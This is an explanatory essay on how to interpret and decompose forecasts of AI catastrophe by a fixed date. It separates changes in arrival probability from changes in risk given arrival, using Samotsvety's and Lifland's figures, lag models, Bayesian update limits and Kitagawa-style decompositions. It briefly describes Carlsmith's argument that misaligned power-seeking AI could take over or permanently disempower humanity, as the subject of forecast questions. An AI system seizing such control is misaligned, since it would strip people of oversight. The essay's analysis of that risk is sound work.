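# When an estimate of AI catastrophe by a fixed date changes: earlier arrival or greater risk given arrival

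## What a "catastrophe by 2100" figure combines

Estimates of the danger from advanced AI often give the probability of a catastrophe by a certain date, such as a 10% chance by 2100. An estimate like this combines a belief about how likely advanced AI is to arrive before that date with a belief about how likely it is to lead to catastrophe if it does. Forecasters often publish only the combined number, so a change in it could come from a change in either belief.

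Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. Her combined estimate is half of 20%, or 10%. After a few years of fast progress, she raises the chance of arrival by 2100 to 80%. She has learned nothing new about how dangerous the technology is, so she keeps her 20%, and her combined estimate rises to 16%. She now thinks an AI catastrophe by 2100 is more likely, but someone who sees only the two combined estimates could easily conclude, wrongly, that she also expects AI to behave worse once it exists.

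The arithmetic is a single multiplication:

fixed-date figure = arrival probability × risk given arrival

The fixed-date figure is the probability that an AI catastrophe happens before a stated date. Arrival is the first development of whatever advanced AI the forecaster has in mind, and the arrival probability is the chance that this happens before that date. Risk given arrival is the probability that arrival, if it happens, leads to catastrophe.

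The formula holds only if catastrophe requires arrival. Otherwise, it needs a second term, the chance of no arrival times the chance of catastrophe without it. Some people's notion of doom includes catastrophes that don't require advanced AI. If the forecaster above also counted engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and gave them a 4% chance in a world without advanced AI, her first total would rise from 10% to 12%, and her second from 16% to 16.8%. The formula also ignores the delay between arrival and catastrophe. AI that arrives in 2095 and causes a catastrophe in 2105 counts towards arrival by 2100 but not towards catastrophe by 2100. A year-by-year version can account for this delay, and for a risk that differs between early and late arrival.

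You can't recover the two probabilities from their product alone. An estimate of 16% could come from someone who thinks arrival is 80% likely, with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it happens, or from someone who thinks arrival is 20% likely, with an 80% chance of catastrophe. These two people would disagree about both probabilities and about what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI extinction for two decades, makes a similar complaint in the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, where he says that people who quote the same number may hold wildly different views.

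### Several quantities with one nickname

"P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, but people use it for different quantities. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several, including the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after human-level AI arrives, or shortly after superintelligence does. He adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us.

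One set of beliefs can produce all of these numbers. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk given arrival at 20% regardless of the date, expects any catastrophe to follow arrival quickly, and gives arrival a 25% chance within thirty years, 50% by 2100 and 90% eventually.

| Kind of figure | Question it answers | Arrival belief that enters | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window | Catastrophe within 30 years from now? | 25% | 5% |
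| Fixed-date | Catastrophe by 2100? | 50% | 10% |
| Without end date | Catastrophe ever? | 90% | 18% |
| Conditional on arrival | Catastrophe, if advanced AI arrives? | none | 20% |

Four people who agreed on everything could each quote a different row of this table as their p(doom) and appear to disagree by a factor of four. Only the last row isolates how dangerous the forecaster thinks the technology is. The end date of the rolling-window figure also depends on when the forecast is made, so "within 30 years" means by 2053 in a 2023 forecast and by 2056 in a 2026 one.

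The same person can sound relaxed or pessimistic depending on the date in the question. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who doubt that current language models lead to human-level AI, but who think human-level AI will be hard to align (hard to give the goals its makers intend). They sound relaxed when asked about catastrophe by 2030, but may sound pessimistic when asked about 2100.

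The figure also depends on what people are assumed to do about the risk. In his thread, Yudkowsky calls for "action-conditional doom", a probability that supposes a particular course of action. If efforts by governments and companies help, an estimate that allows for them will be lower than one that supposes nobody tries. This difference concerns the risk given arrival, and it can go unnoticed when two forecasts use the same date and the same definition of AI.

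### What counts as arrival

The multiplication makes sense only if both factors refer to the same event, and forecasters have at least four names for it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, though definitions vary. Transformative AI is usually defined by its effect, as AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition concerns feasibility, so it can be met before anyone adopts the machines.

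The concept of an APS system comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. APS stands for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, and its model of the world represents with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would achieve. It does not have to be better than people at everything, so it could exist well before HLMI does.

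The wording of a question may shift a forecast by decades. In the survey Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, the combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI, which concerns every task, by 2047. The survey also asked about full automation of labor, which requires that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast gave that an even chance by 2116, about seventy years later, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect a framing effect, and they note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

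The year 2100 falls inside that gap, so arrival by then is more likely than not with the first wording and less likely than not with the second. Multiplying each probability by the same 20% risk given arrival gives one fixed-date figure above 10% and one below it, a difference that comes entirely from the arrival estimates.

### What counts as catastrophe

The second factor also depends on definitions. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction qualifies, but so might a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, which writers on AI call disempowerment. Takeover means that AI systems seize that control, and it may or may not kill anyone. Carlsmith treats disempowerment and catastrophe as separate steps. The fifth premise of his six-part argument is that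 AI systems permanently disempower more or less all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 he put the chance of the whole sequence by 2070 at about 5%. This fixed-date figure covers only catastrophe caused by misaligned systems seeking power, and he says there are other ways to worry about AI.

He chose 2070 to keep in mind that he and many of his readers should expect to live to see the claims tested. He notes that the main arguments do not depend on the systems appearing in any particular period, so he, at least, regards the date and the danger as largely separable.

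One comment on King's essay describes how two people can misunderstand each other's p(doom). Alice gives 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob gives 5%, meaning extinction, although he also considers disempowerment very likely and accepts it as a downside of building AI. Alice concludes that Bob thinks humanity will almost certainly stay in charge. Another commenter, replying to the Yudkowsky thread, lists takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by AI and the loss of all value in the future as distinct events with "pretty different" probabilities.

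### The Samotsvety forecasts of 2022

Forecasts published in 2022 by the group Samotsvety show how these differences get lost. The group's members had strong records in public prediction contests. Eli Lifland, one of its founders, collected answers to five questions about AI from eleven forecasters. Two of the questions grew out of his review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The other three came from the FTX Foundation, a philanthropic fund, which had its own definition of AGI, roughly AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap machines able to replace all human labor would.

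| Question | All eleven | Five with less involvement in effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
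| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

The middle column covers forecasters who, before joining the group, had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement with a longstanding concern about AI risk. Lifland reported their forecasts separately to reduce worries about in-group bias.

The 25% is a fixed-date figure, so it has already been reduced by the chance that advanced AI doesn't arrive in time, while the 38% is conditional on arrival. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't give takeover's share of the risk. Future Matters, a monthly newsletter on longtermism, made this calculation when it summarized the forecasts in September 2022. It got about 66% and inferred that takeover made up roughly two-thirds of the group's overall AI risk.

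Lifland pointed this out. He divided the 25% by the group's 81% probability of transformative AI, which gave a conditional figure of about 31% that he could compare with the other conditional figure, 38%. Dividing 31 by 38 gives about 82%. The newsletter changed its text to say that takeover makes up roughly four fifths of the risk.

The correction fixes the main fault, but the result is still rough. The 81% refers to transformative AI, while the 38% refers to AGI in the FTX Foundation's sense. If Lifland had used the group's 73% for AGI by 2100, the conditional takeover risk would have been 34% and takeover's share about 90%. (That swap has its own flaw, because the AGI questions did not set aside earlier catastrophes.) The dates also differ, since the 38% is conditional on AGI by 2070 and has no deadline for the catastrophe, while the 25% covers only takeovers by 2100. A takeover in 2105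 by an AGI that arrived in 2069 would count towards the 38% but not the 25%.

The averaging causes a smaller problem. For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Even if each forecaster's probabilities multiply correctly, the averages may not. Suppose one person gives arrival 90% and risk given arrival 50%, for a product of 45%, and another gives 50% and 2%, for a product of 1%. The geometric mean of odds is 75% for arrival and 8.3% for the product, which implies a risk given arrival of 11.1%. Averaging their two conditional risks the same way gives 12.5%. The forecasters weren't asked for the risk given arrival, so the 31% is a decent estimate of what the group would have answered.

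The division is rough, but it shows differences in risk given arrival that the headline figures obscure. The five forecasters in the middle column gave takeover by 2100 a 14% chance, against 25% for the whole group, though they thought transformative AI by 2100 slightly more likely. Their implied takeover risk given arrival is 14/86, or about 16%, roughly half the group's. Lifland's implied risk is higher than the group's, at about 44%, because he gave 35% for takeover and 80% for transformative AI. He and his colleagues agreed almost exactly about arrival, so their disagreement was about what happens afterwards.

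The same division matters when one forecaster gives two figures at different times. Suppose the Samotsvety forecasters had come back a year later with 95% for transformative AI by 2100 and the same 31% for takeover given arrival. Their estimate of AI takeover by 2100 would have risen from 25% to about 29%. A headline reporting the increase would have been accurate, but many people would have taken it to mean that the forecasters now thought advanced AI more dangerous, when they had only raised their probability that it would arrive by 2100.

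## How the figure moves when only the arrival date moves

Multiplying one arrival probability by one risk ignores the lag (the time between arrival and the catastrophe it causes) and any difference in risk between early and late arrivals. You can account for both by doing the multiplication separately for each possible arrival year and adding up the results:

fixed-date figure = sum over years t up to H of f(t) × r(t) × G(H − t)

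H is the end date, and f(t) is the probability that AI arrives in year t. These yearly probabilities and the probability of no arrival at all make up the arrival distribution. The risk given arrival in year t is r(t), and its values across all years form the risk curve. G(s) is the share of eventual catastrophes that occur within s years of arrival, so for arrival in year t, G(H − t) is the share that occur by H.

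Suppose there is a 3% chance that AI arrives in 2040 and a 20% risk of catastrophe if it does. Suppose also that half of any catastrophes come within ten years of arrival and all of them within sixty. Arrival in 2040 then adds 3% × 20% × 50%, or 0.3 percentage points, to the estimate for 2050, and 0.6 points to the estimate for 2100. The full estimate for a given date is the sum of these contributions from every arrival year up to that date. If the risk is the same whichever year AI arrives and catastrophe follows at once, the sum equals the probability of arrival by that date times the risk given arrival.

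Epidemiologists use sums of this form. *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* describes one for AIDS, in which the number of new cases at any time is the sum of all earlier infections, each weighted by the chance that the disease takes exactly the time since that infection to appear.

Earlier arrival can raise the sum in three ways while the risk curve stays exactly where it was:

- More of the arrival probability falls before the end date. This is all that happened to the forecaster who went from 50% to 80% for arrival by 2100 and kept her 20% risk.
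- The mix of arrival years changes. If early arrivals carry more risk than late ones, moving probability from 2080 to 2035 raises the figure for 2100, even though the total chance of arrival by 2100 is the same. (If late arrivals carried more risk, the same move would lower it.)
- Harm has more time to happen before the end date.

The average risk given arrival goes up because the forecaster now thinks the more dangerous of the two arrival dates, 2035 and 2080, is more likely. This rise is easy to mistake for a change of mind about danger, but she has not become more pessimistic about AI that arrives in either year.

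### Lag and the choice of end date

How much the extra time for harm matters depends on the end date. A forecaster might give AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2040, 30% in 2045, 20% in 2070 and 10% in 2095, and a 20% chance of never arriving. She puts the risk of catastrophe given arrival at 20%, whatever the year. She thinks any catastrophe is equally likely to come at any point in the twenty years after arrival, so a quarter of that risk falls within the first five years and half within the first ten.

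Now she moves every arrival date forward by five years, to 2035, 2040, 2065 and 2090. Her chance of arrival is still 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Her risk curve is flat, so the mix of years makes no difference either. Any change in her figures comes from the extra five years.

| End date | Ignoring lag | With lag, original dates | With lag, dates five years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10% | 3.5% | 6% |
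| 2100 | 16% | 14.5% | 15% |

With the original dates, AI that arrives in 2040 has ten years to cause a catastrophe by 2050, and AI that arrives in 2045 has five. Half of 20% plus a quarter of 30% is 17.5%, and a fifth of that gives a 3.5% chance of catastrophe by 2050. After the move, the two arrivals have fifteen and ten years, which raises the chance to 6%. The 2050 figure rises by about 70%, while the 2100 figure rises by half a percentage point, all of it from the one arrival that is still too late for its full risk to fall before 2100. If the lag between arrival and catastrophe were many decades, the 2100 figure would be sensitive too. Someone who expects catastrophe within a few years of arrival can ignore the lag when estimating the risk by 2100, but probably shouldn't when estimating it by 2050.

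Lag also skews estimates of the risk given arrival that come from dividing the chance of catastrophe by the chance of arrival, as Lifland did with the Samotsvety forecasts. Dividing this forecaster's original 3.5% by her 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives 7%, about a third of the risk she believes in. For 2100 the division gives 18%, which is close to what she believes.

Epidemiologists had the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. As *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* explains, two to three weeks could pass between a patient's first symptoms and the final outcome, so in a growing epidemic most reported cases had no known outcome yet. Dividing deaths so far by cases so far made the disease look less deadly than it was. *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time* describes a correction by Nishiura and colleagues that weights each day's cases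 by the share of their eventual deaths expected by now. The same correction works for the forecaster. Weighting her arrivals by the share of catastrophes expected by 2050 reduces the 50% to 17.5%, and dividing 3.5% by 17.5% gives the original 20%.

Epidemiologists can estimate the delay from past outbreaks or hospital records. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, so G is a guess, and if a forecaster doesn't state hers, others have to guess what it was.

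### Lifland's risk curve

Forecasters rarely publish estimates of how AI risk varies with the arrival date, but Lifland did. In *Forecasting thread*, Lifland (2022) said that no survey he knew of had asked for such estimates, and he invited people to post their own. He put the overall probability of existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%. This figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI and has no end date, so it doesn't conflict with the 35% he gave for misaligned takeover by 2100.

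He then split the 50% by arrival date. His estimate of the risk given arrival falls from 65% for the earliest arrivals to 45% for the latest, mainly because he thought more time would help technical alignment work. He called the exercise exploratory and the numbers a very rough translation of his intuitions. His post doesn't define AGI either, and one reader asked which definition he was using.

The table below sets his forecasts beside an invented set of earlier arrival dates. The invented forecaster accepts every one of Lifland's risks and differs only about when AGI arrives. Each contribution is an arrival share multiplied by the risk in its row. (The period before 2025 has since passed, but the table keeps it as it stood in 2022.)

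| AGI arrives | Risk given arrival | Lifland's share | Contribution | Invented share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 1% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.80% | 30% | 18.00% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.40% | 40% | 22.00% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.50% | 19% | 9.50% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.10% | 10% | 4.50% |
| **Arrivals before 2060** | | 62% | 33.35% | 90% | 50.15% |
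| **All arrivals** | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 54.65% |

Ignoring lag, the risk from arrivals before 2060 rises by 16.8 points, from 33.35% to 50.15%. But the risk without an end date rises by only 4.2 points, from 50.45% to 54.65%.

Most of the increase before 2060 comes from the extra arrival probability. Lifland's average risk for arrivals before 2060 is 33.35/62, or about 53.8%. If the chance of arrival by 2060 rose to 90% and this average stayed the same, the figure would rise to 48.4%, accounting for about fifteen of the seventeen points. The rest comes from a larger share of the arrivals before 2060 falling in the earlier, riskier years.

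Without an end date, earlier arrival can change the figure only by changing the mix of arrival periods. Lifland's shares add up to 100%, so he leaves no chance that AGI never arrives, and earlier dates can't make arrival more likely overall. They also can't give harm more time to occur before a deadline, because there is none. The whole 4.2-point change comes from his assigning lower risk to later arrival. If he had put the risk at 50% for every period, the figure before 2060 would still have risen from 31% to 45%, but the figure without an end date would have stayed at 50%.

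Lifland's table doesn't divide the arrivals after 2060, so it gives only a range for his 2100 figure. The figure would be 33.35% if all of those arrivals came after 2100, and 50.45% if all of them came before. With the invented shares, the range is 50.15% to 54.65%.

A forecaster may not be able to move her arrival dates without also changing the risk curve. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Lifland's thread had much shorter timelines than Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a long report on when transformative AI might arrive. He wrote that if he held her timelines, his overall probability of doom would be below 50%. Supposing only that AGI arrives in 2042 was different, because he then gave some probability to what he called "weird" worlds, such as one where a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a ban that lasts until North Korea builds AGI fifteen years later. He thought such worlds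 were probably more dangerous than the one Cotra expected, because building AI would be cheaper by then and progress after the ban would be faster.

So r(2042) depends partly on what the forecaster thinks would have delayed AI until 2042. Someone who comes to expect AGI by 2030 may also have to raise her risk for 2042, even if her beliefs about how hard AI is to control haven't changed, because on her new view AGI could arrive that late only if something unusual had delayed it. The invented shares in the table don't account for this. It would probably change the totals by a few points at most, since it matters most for the late years, which have little weight once a forecaster expects early arrival.

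### Why the figure stops rising

A forecaster who is already nearly certain that AI will arrive before the end date can raise her figure only slightly by expecting it sooner. With a flat 20% risk given arrival and no lag, raising the probability of arrival by 2100 from 50% to 80% adds six points to the figure, but raising it from 95% to 99% adds less than one. At 100% the figure is saturated, meaning that it equals the risk given arrival and nothing she learns about arrival dates can raise it.

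With a sloping risk curve, the ceiling is the average risk across arrival years, weighted by the probability of each, so it can still change when those probabilities change. The change is small on Lifland's curve. If the invented forecaster became certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, her figure without an end date would rise from 54.65% to 60%. A much steeper curve would allow a larger change.

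Expecting AI to arrive sooner raises the estimate less for a distant end date, because arrival by then already seemed likely. A forecaster might go from 50% to 80% for arrival by 2050, but only from 95% to 99% for arrival by 2100. If she keeps the risk given arrival at 20%, her estimate of catastrophe rises from 10% to 16% for 2050 and from 19% to 19.8% for 2100. She would seem much more worried if she published only the 2050 figure, whereas the 2100 figure alone would suggest that progress in AI had barely changed her views.

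The probability of arrival can't exceed 100%, which limits how much earlier arrival alone can raise the figure. If the risk given arrival is the same whatever the arrival date, and there is no lag between arrival and catastrophe, the figure can be multiplied by at most one divided by the old arrival probability. Someone who started at 50% for arrival can at most double her figure this way, and someone who started at 80% can raise it by at most a quarter. Carlsmith put 65% on APS systems arriving by 2070 and 5% on catastrophe by the same date. Under these assumptions, becoming certain of arrival would have raised his 5% to only about 7.7%, so earlier arrival can't be the whole reason he later more than doubled his estimate.

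An earlier expected arrival date can raise the estimate most for people who doubt that AI will arrive by the deadline. If someone gives arrival by 2100 a 5% chance and the risk of catastrophe given arrival is 20%, her estimate of catastrophe by 2100 is 1%. If she became certain that AI would arrive by then, her estimate would rise twentyfold, to 20%, without any change in her view of how dangerous AI would be.

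### Rises that a forecaster can see coming

If a forecaster expects AI to progress, and her figure will go up as it does, it seems that she should raise the figure now. Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief (a credence) to be updated on evidence by fixed rules, often say that you can't predict the direction of your next change of mind, because if you could, you would already have made it.

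In an essay written after the release of GPT-4, Carlsmith argues that this is a mistake. One of his examples comes from Katja Grace, first author on the survey of AI researchers. You are in a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and you know that if there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will say so. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance it is big and will kill you, and a 90% chance it is small and you'll survive. So your chance of dying is 8%. You will probably pass the place for the sign and see nothing, and your chance of dying will then be 10%.

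You can predict this rise with 80% confidence, but your estimate should still be 8% now, because there is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your chance of dying will fall to zero. The average of the two outcomes, 80% of 10% plus 20% of zero, is the 8% you started with. The rules of probability require this average to equal your current estimate, but a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall.

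The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2023) gives a short proof that a Bayesian cannot be sure now that her credence will at some point be higher than it is today. If she were sure, she could wait for the first moment when it was higher, and her credence at that moment, averaged over the possible outcomes, would be above today's. But by a standard theorem, this average equals today's credence.

The waterfall stands for AI's arrival, and its size for how dangerous AI turns out to be. Passing the place where the sign would be changes only the probability that there is a waterfall. If there is one, the chance that it is big stays at 10%, so the chance of dying can't go above 10% until you learn something about its size.

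That last condition matters a lot. Suppose you could hear a big waterfall from a mile away. When you reached the place for the sign, there would be an 8% chance that you heard the roar and knew you were about to die, and a 92% chance that you heard nothing and knew you were safe. Your chance of dying would still start at 8%, but now it would probably fall when you got there.

Carlsmith thinks the second situation is more common. He says people should generally expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe, so someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should mostly expect to become less worried. The exception is someone who thinks AGI by 2070 is more likely than not, sees a small risk if it comes, and doubts that good evidence about that risk will come early. She should expect to become more worried as AGI gets closer, and less worried once it has turned out to be safe.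 Carlsmith expects some clues about the danger beforehand, but he leaves open the order in which the evidence will arrive.

In Grace's other example, the probability rises and then falls. You plan to leave on a long car trip at three in the afternoon, and there is a 10% chance that the trip will be cancelled. As three o'clock approaches with the plan intact, your chance of having a car accident today gradually rises. Once you are driving, it falls because less of the journey is left.

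An AI forecast could follow the same path. Suppose AI arrives, and the forecaster from the lag example still puts the risk at 20%, with any catastrophe equally likely at any time in the next twenty years. After ten safe years, half of the risk period has passed, and her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe still to come is about 11%. After fifteen safe years, it is about 6%. Her figure would also fall if AI failed to arrive. With her original dates and no lag, her figure for 2100 was 16%, but it would drop to 12% if 2040 and 2045 both passed without AI. In both cases, her estimate of the risk at the moment AI arrives would be unchanged.

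As Carlsmith puts it, you should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that your credence will grow x-fold. For example, you should give at most a 50% chance to its doubling and at most a 10% chance to its growing tenfold. This is because your current credence should equal the average of your possible later credences, weighted by their probability. If a credence of 1% had a 20% chance of reaching 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 2% to the average, and the other possibilities couldn't bring it back down to 1% because no credence can be below zero.

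This argument covers your credence at one later date, but the same limit holds for the chance that your credence will ever reach the higher level, even briefly. This follows from a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, which Ramdas derives in a few lines in *Proof of Ville's inequality*.

The waterfall example meets the limit exactly. Your credence rises from 8% to 10%, a factor of 1.25, and the chance of seeing no sign is 1/1.25, or 80%. Any larger rise would have to be less likely. If your credence were 50% after you passed the place for the sign, it would have grown by a factor of 6.25, which you should have given at most a 16% chance beforehand. The missing sign accounts for only two percentage points of that increase. Either you also saw surprising evidence that the waterfall is big, which would account for the other 40, or the 8% didn't accurately state what you believed.

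The same limit applies to the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance that she will ever come down to 99%, because her credence in avoiding it would have to grow a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%. No similar limit applies to how likely a credence is to shrink, so a forecaster who puts catastrophe at 1% could reasonably be almost sure that her estimate will end up near zero.

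Real forecasters break these rules. Carlsmith reports that many people's worry about AI, including his own, varies from day to day. Grace suggested to him that people may hold only part of their evidence in mind at a time, with different considerations standing out on different days. If a forecaster's estimate grows faster than the limit allows, they may have seen something very surprising, or their first number may have been careless. Carlsmith thinks it is better in such cases to say "oops" and move on than to keep an old number in order to look consistent.

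### The same mistake in cancer screening

Medicine has a similar problem, called lead-time bias. In an example from the National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers*, a man's symptoms lead to a diagnosis of lung cancer at 67, and he dies at 70. Among patients like him, five-year survival (the share still alive five years after diagnosis) is 0%. If screening had found the cancer when he was 60 and he had still died at 70, five-year survival for such patients would have been 100%.

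In both cases a date moves relative to a fixed window, and people mistake the result for a change in how deadly something is. Earlier diagnosis makes cancer look less deadly, whereas earlier arrival makes AI look deadlier. The improvement in cancer survival is an illusion, because the man dies on the same day whether or not he has the test. But if AI arrives earlier, any catastrophe it causes probably comes earlier too, so the chance of one by 2050 really is higher.

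Even experts seem to misread survival figures. The National Cancer Institute describes a study in which researchers asked 412 American doctors about two hypothetical screening tests. 76% wrongly believed that better five-year survival shows that a test saves lives, while 81% correctly said this about lower mortality. The doctors were also three times as likely to say they would recommend the test with the irrelevant survival data as the one shown to reduce deaths.

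## Splitting a change between arrival and risk given arrival

If a forecaster publishes her arrival probability and her risk given arrival both before and after a revision, you can work out how much of the change in her overall estimate came from each. But that estimate is the product of the two numbers, so if both changed, part of the change comes from the two together.

This time, the forecaster who gave arrival by 2100 a 50% chance and put the risk given arrival at 20% raises both figures, to 80% and 25%. Her estimate of catastrophe by 2100 doubles from 10% to 20%. The aim is to divide this ten-percentage-point increase into an arrival effect, which comes from her new beliefs about when AI arrives, and a risk effect, which comes from her new beliefs about how dangerous it will be.

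If we change arrival first, to 80%, with the risk still at 20%, her figure becomes 16%, so the arrival effect is 6 points and the risk effect is the other 4. But we could just as well change the risk first. With the risk at 25% and arrival still at 50%, her figure becomes 12.5%, so the risk effect is 2.5 points and the arrival effect is 7.5.

Her figure can be drawn as the area of a rectangle whose width is her arrival probability and whose height is her risk given arrival. Raising the arrival probability adds a strip down the side, which is 6 points. Raising the risk adds a strip along the top, which is 2.5 points. The corner where the strips meet adds another 30% × 5%, or 1.5 points, and exists only because both numbers went up. The disagreement arises because the corner is counted toward whichever number is changed last.

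A corner of 1.5 points out of ten doesn't matter much, but after a large revision the corner can be most of the change. If someone raises her estimate of arrival from 5% to 90% and her estimate of risk given arrival from 5% to 50%, her overall figure rises by 44.75 points, from 0.25% to 45%. The arrival effect is 4.25 of those points if you change arrival first, and 42.5 if you change risk first. A commentator could therefore use the same four numbers to attribute almost all of the change to either earlier arrival or greater risk.

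Banks have this problem when they explain why a forecast of credit losses differs from the previous one. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the usual practice, called a walk, in which an analyst replaces the old inputs with the new ones one at a time and reruns the forecast each time. The steps add up to the full change in any order, but the amount credited to each input depends on the order. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) states that there is no theoretical reason to prefer one order over another.

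Sometimes the forecaster's earlier estimates show which belief changed first. If she had published 16% a year before she published 20%, with a breakdown each time, you would know that her estimate of arrival changed first and could report 6 points for the first revision and 4 for the second. Usually, though, both beliefs change gradually over the same few years and nobody records which changed first.

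### Kitagawa's average

The standard solution comes from demography. A country can have a higher death rate than its neighbour because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa, a professor of sociology and demography at the University of Chicago, published a way to separate the two. She measured the effect of each difference while holding the other quantity at its average across the two populations. For a forecast, this gives:

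arrival effect = change in arrival probability × average of the old and new risk

risk effect = change in risk × average of the old and new arrival probability

In the example, the arrival effect is 30% × 22.5%, or 6.75 points, and the risk effect is 5% × 65%, or 3.25 points. These are also the averages of the answers from the two orders, so Kitagawa's method splits the corner of the rectangle equally between the two effects.

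Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, works through a case with the same structure. Average earnings across all men equal the average earnings of those who earned anything, multiplied by the share who did. The share corresponds to the arrival probability, and the average among earners to the risk given arrival. In 1980, average earnings across all men in the United States were $7,847 for Black men and $13,704 for white men. Of the $5,857 gap, the formula attributes $4,370, or about 75%, to the lower average pay of Black men who earned, and $1,487 to the smaller share who earned anything.

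Kitagawa, as quoted by Das Gupta, argues that the two quantities' averages over the period are the logical weights because the quantities seldom change independently and both were changing during the period. This seems right for forecasters too, since one event, such as the release of a surprisingly capable model, could easily change both beliefs. There is also a mathematical argument for using the averages. One method that Mei and Lin review moves every input gradually from its old value to its new one, all at the same pace, and adds up each input's effect along the way. For a product of two numbers, this gives exactly Kitagawa's split.

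Some people would rather report the corner, or interaction, separately. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, note that Kitagawa also offered a version with a third component for it. Das Gupta objects that the interaction arises only because the analyst has taken one of the two populations as the standard, and that the extra terms multiply quickly, since four factors produce eleven. In one of his examples, the American birth rate fell by 3.536 births per thousand people between 1940 and 1988. If you take 1940 as the standard, lower birth rates among people of the same age and sex account for 2.940 of this and changes in the age and sex structure for 0.620, which overshoots the total by 0.024. Kitagawa's average gives 2.928 and 0.608, which add up to the total exactly.

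The interaction hardly matters there because it is small. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) warns that when it isn't small, different methods can give quite different answers. For the forecaster who went from 0.25% to 45%, Kitagawa's average gives an arrival effect of 23.4 points and a risk effect of 21.4. These figures are a reasonable summary, but they don't show that 38 of the 45 points needed both changes. It is probably best to report the average and to mention the interaction when it is a large part of the total.

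The same averaging works for longer arguments. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each with its own probability, so there are 720 orders in which someone could update them. Averaging over every order gives what game theorists call the Shapley value. This takes less work than the number of orders suggests, because they pass through only 64 different combinations of old and new probabilities. Mei and Lin also describe a two-stage version, which first splits the change between arrival and everything that follows it, then divides the second part among the later premises. With this version, the arrival effect stays the same however finely someone divides the risk.

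None of these methods finds causes. Das Gupta cautions that hidden forces may lie behind the factors, and that this kind of analysis can't identify them. A risk effect of 3.25 points shows that the forecaster now thinks AI is more dangerous, but not why she changed her mind.

### Proportional changes

Percentage points are a poor measure of change when probabilities are small. A forecaster who goes from 0.1% to 1% has moved by less than one point, but she now thinks catastrophe is ten times as likely. Ratios are easier to work with for changes like this. In the main example, the probability of arrival rose by a factor of 1.6 and the risk given arrival by a factor of 1.25, so the overall estimate rose by a factor of 1.6 × 1.25 = 2. These factors are the same whichever change is counted first, so there is no shared part of the increase to divide between them.

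To divide the change into shares, you can take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. The natural logarithms of 1.6 and 1.25 are 0.470 and 0.223, which add up to 0.693, the logarithm of 2. By this measure, arrival accounts for about 68% of the change and risk given arrival for about 32%. Multiplying each share by the ten-point rise converts it back into points.

| Method | Arrival effect | Risk effect |
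|---|---|---|
| Arrival changes first | 6 points | 4 points |
| Risk changes first | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Kitagawa's average | 6.75 points | 3.25 points |
| Logarithmic split | 6.78 points | 3.22 points |

According to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), Kitagawa also proposed a multiplicative method for ratios in 1964 that, like her earlier method, treated the two populations symmetrically. Energy researchers use the logarithmic split to explain changes in emissions, and *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) is a practical guide to it. In *Energy and environmental studies*, de Boer (2018) split a change in Dutch carbon dioxide emissions among five factors and found that the logarithmic and averaging methods gave very similar results.

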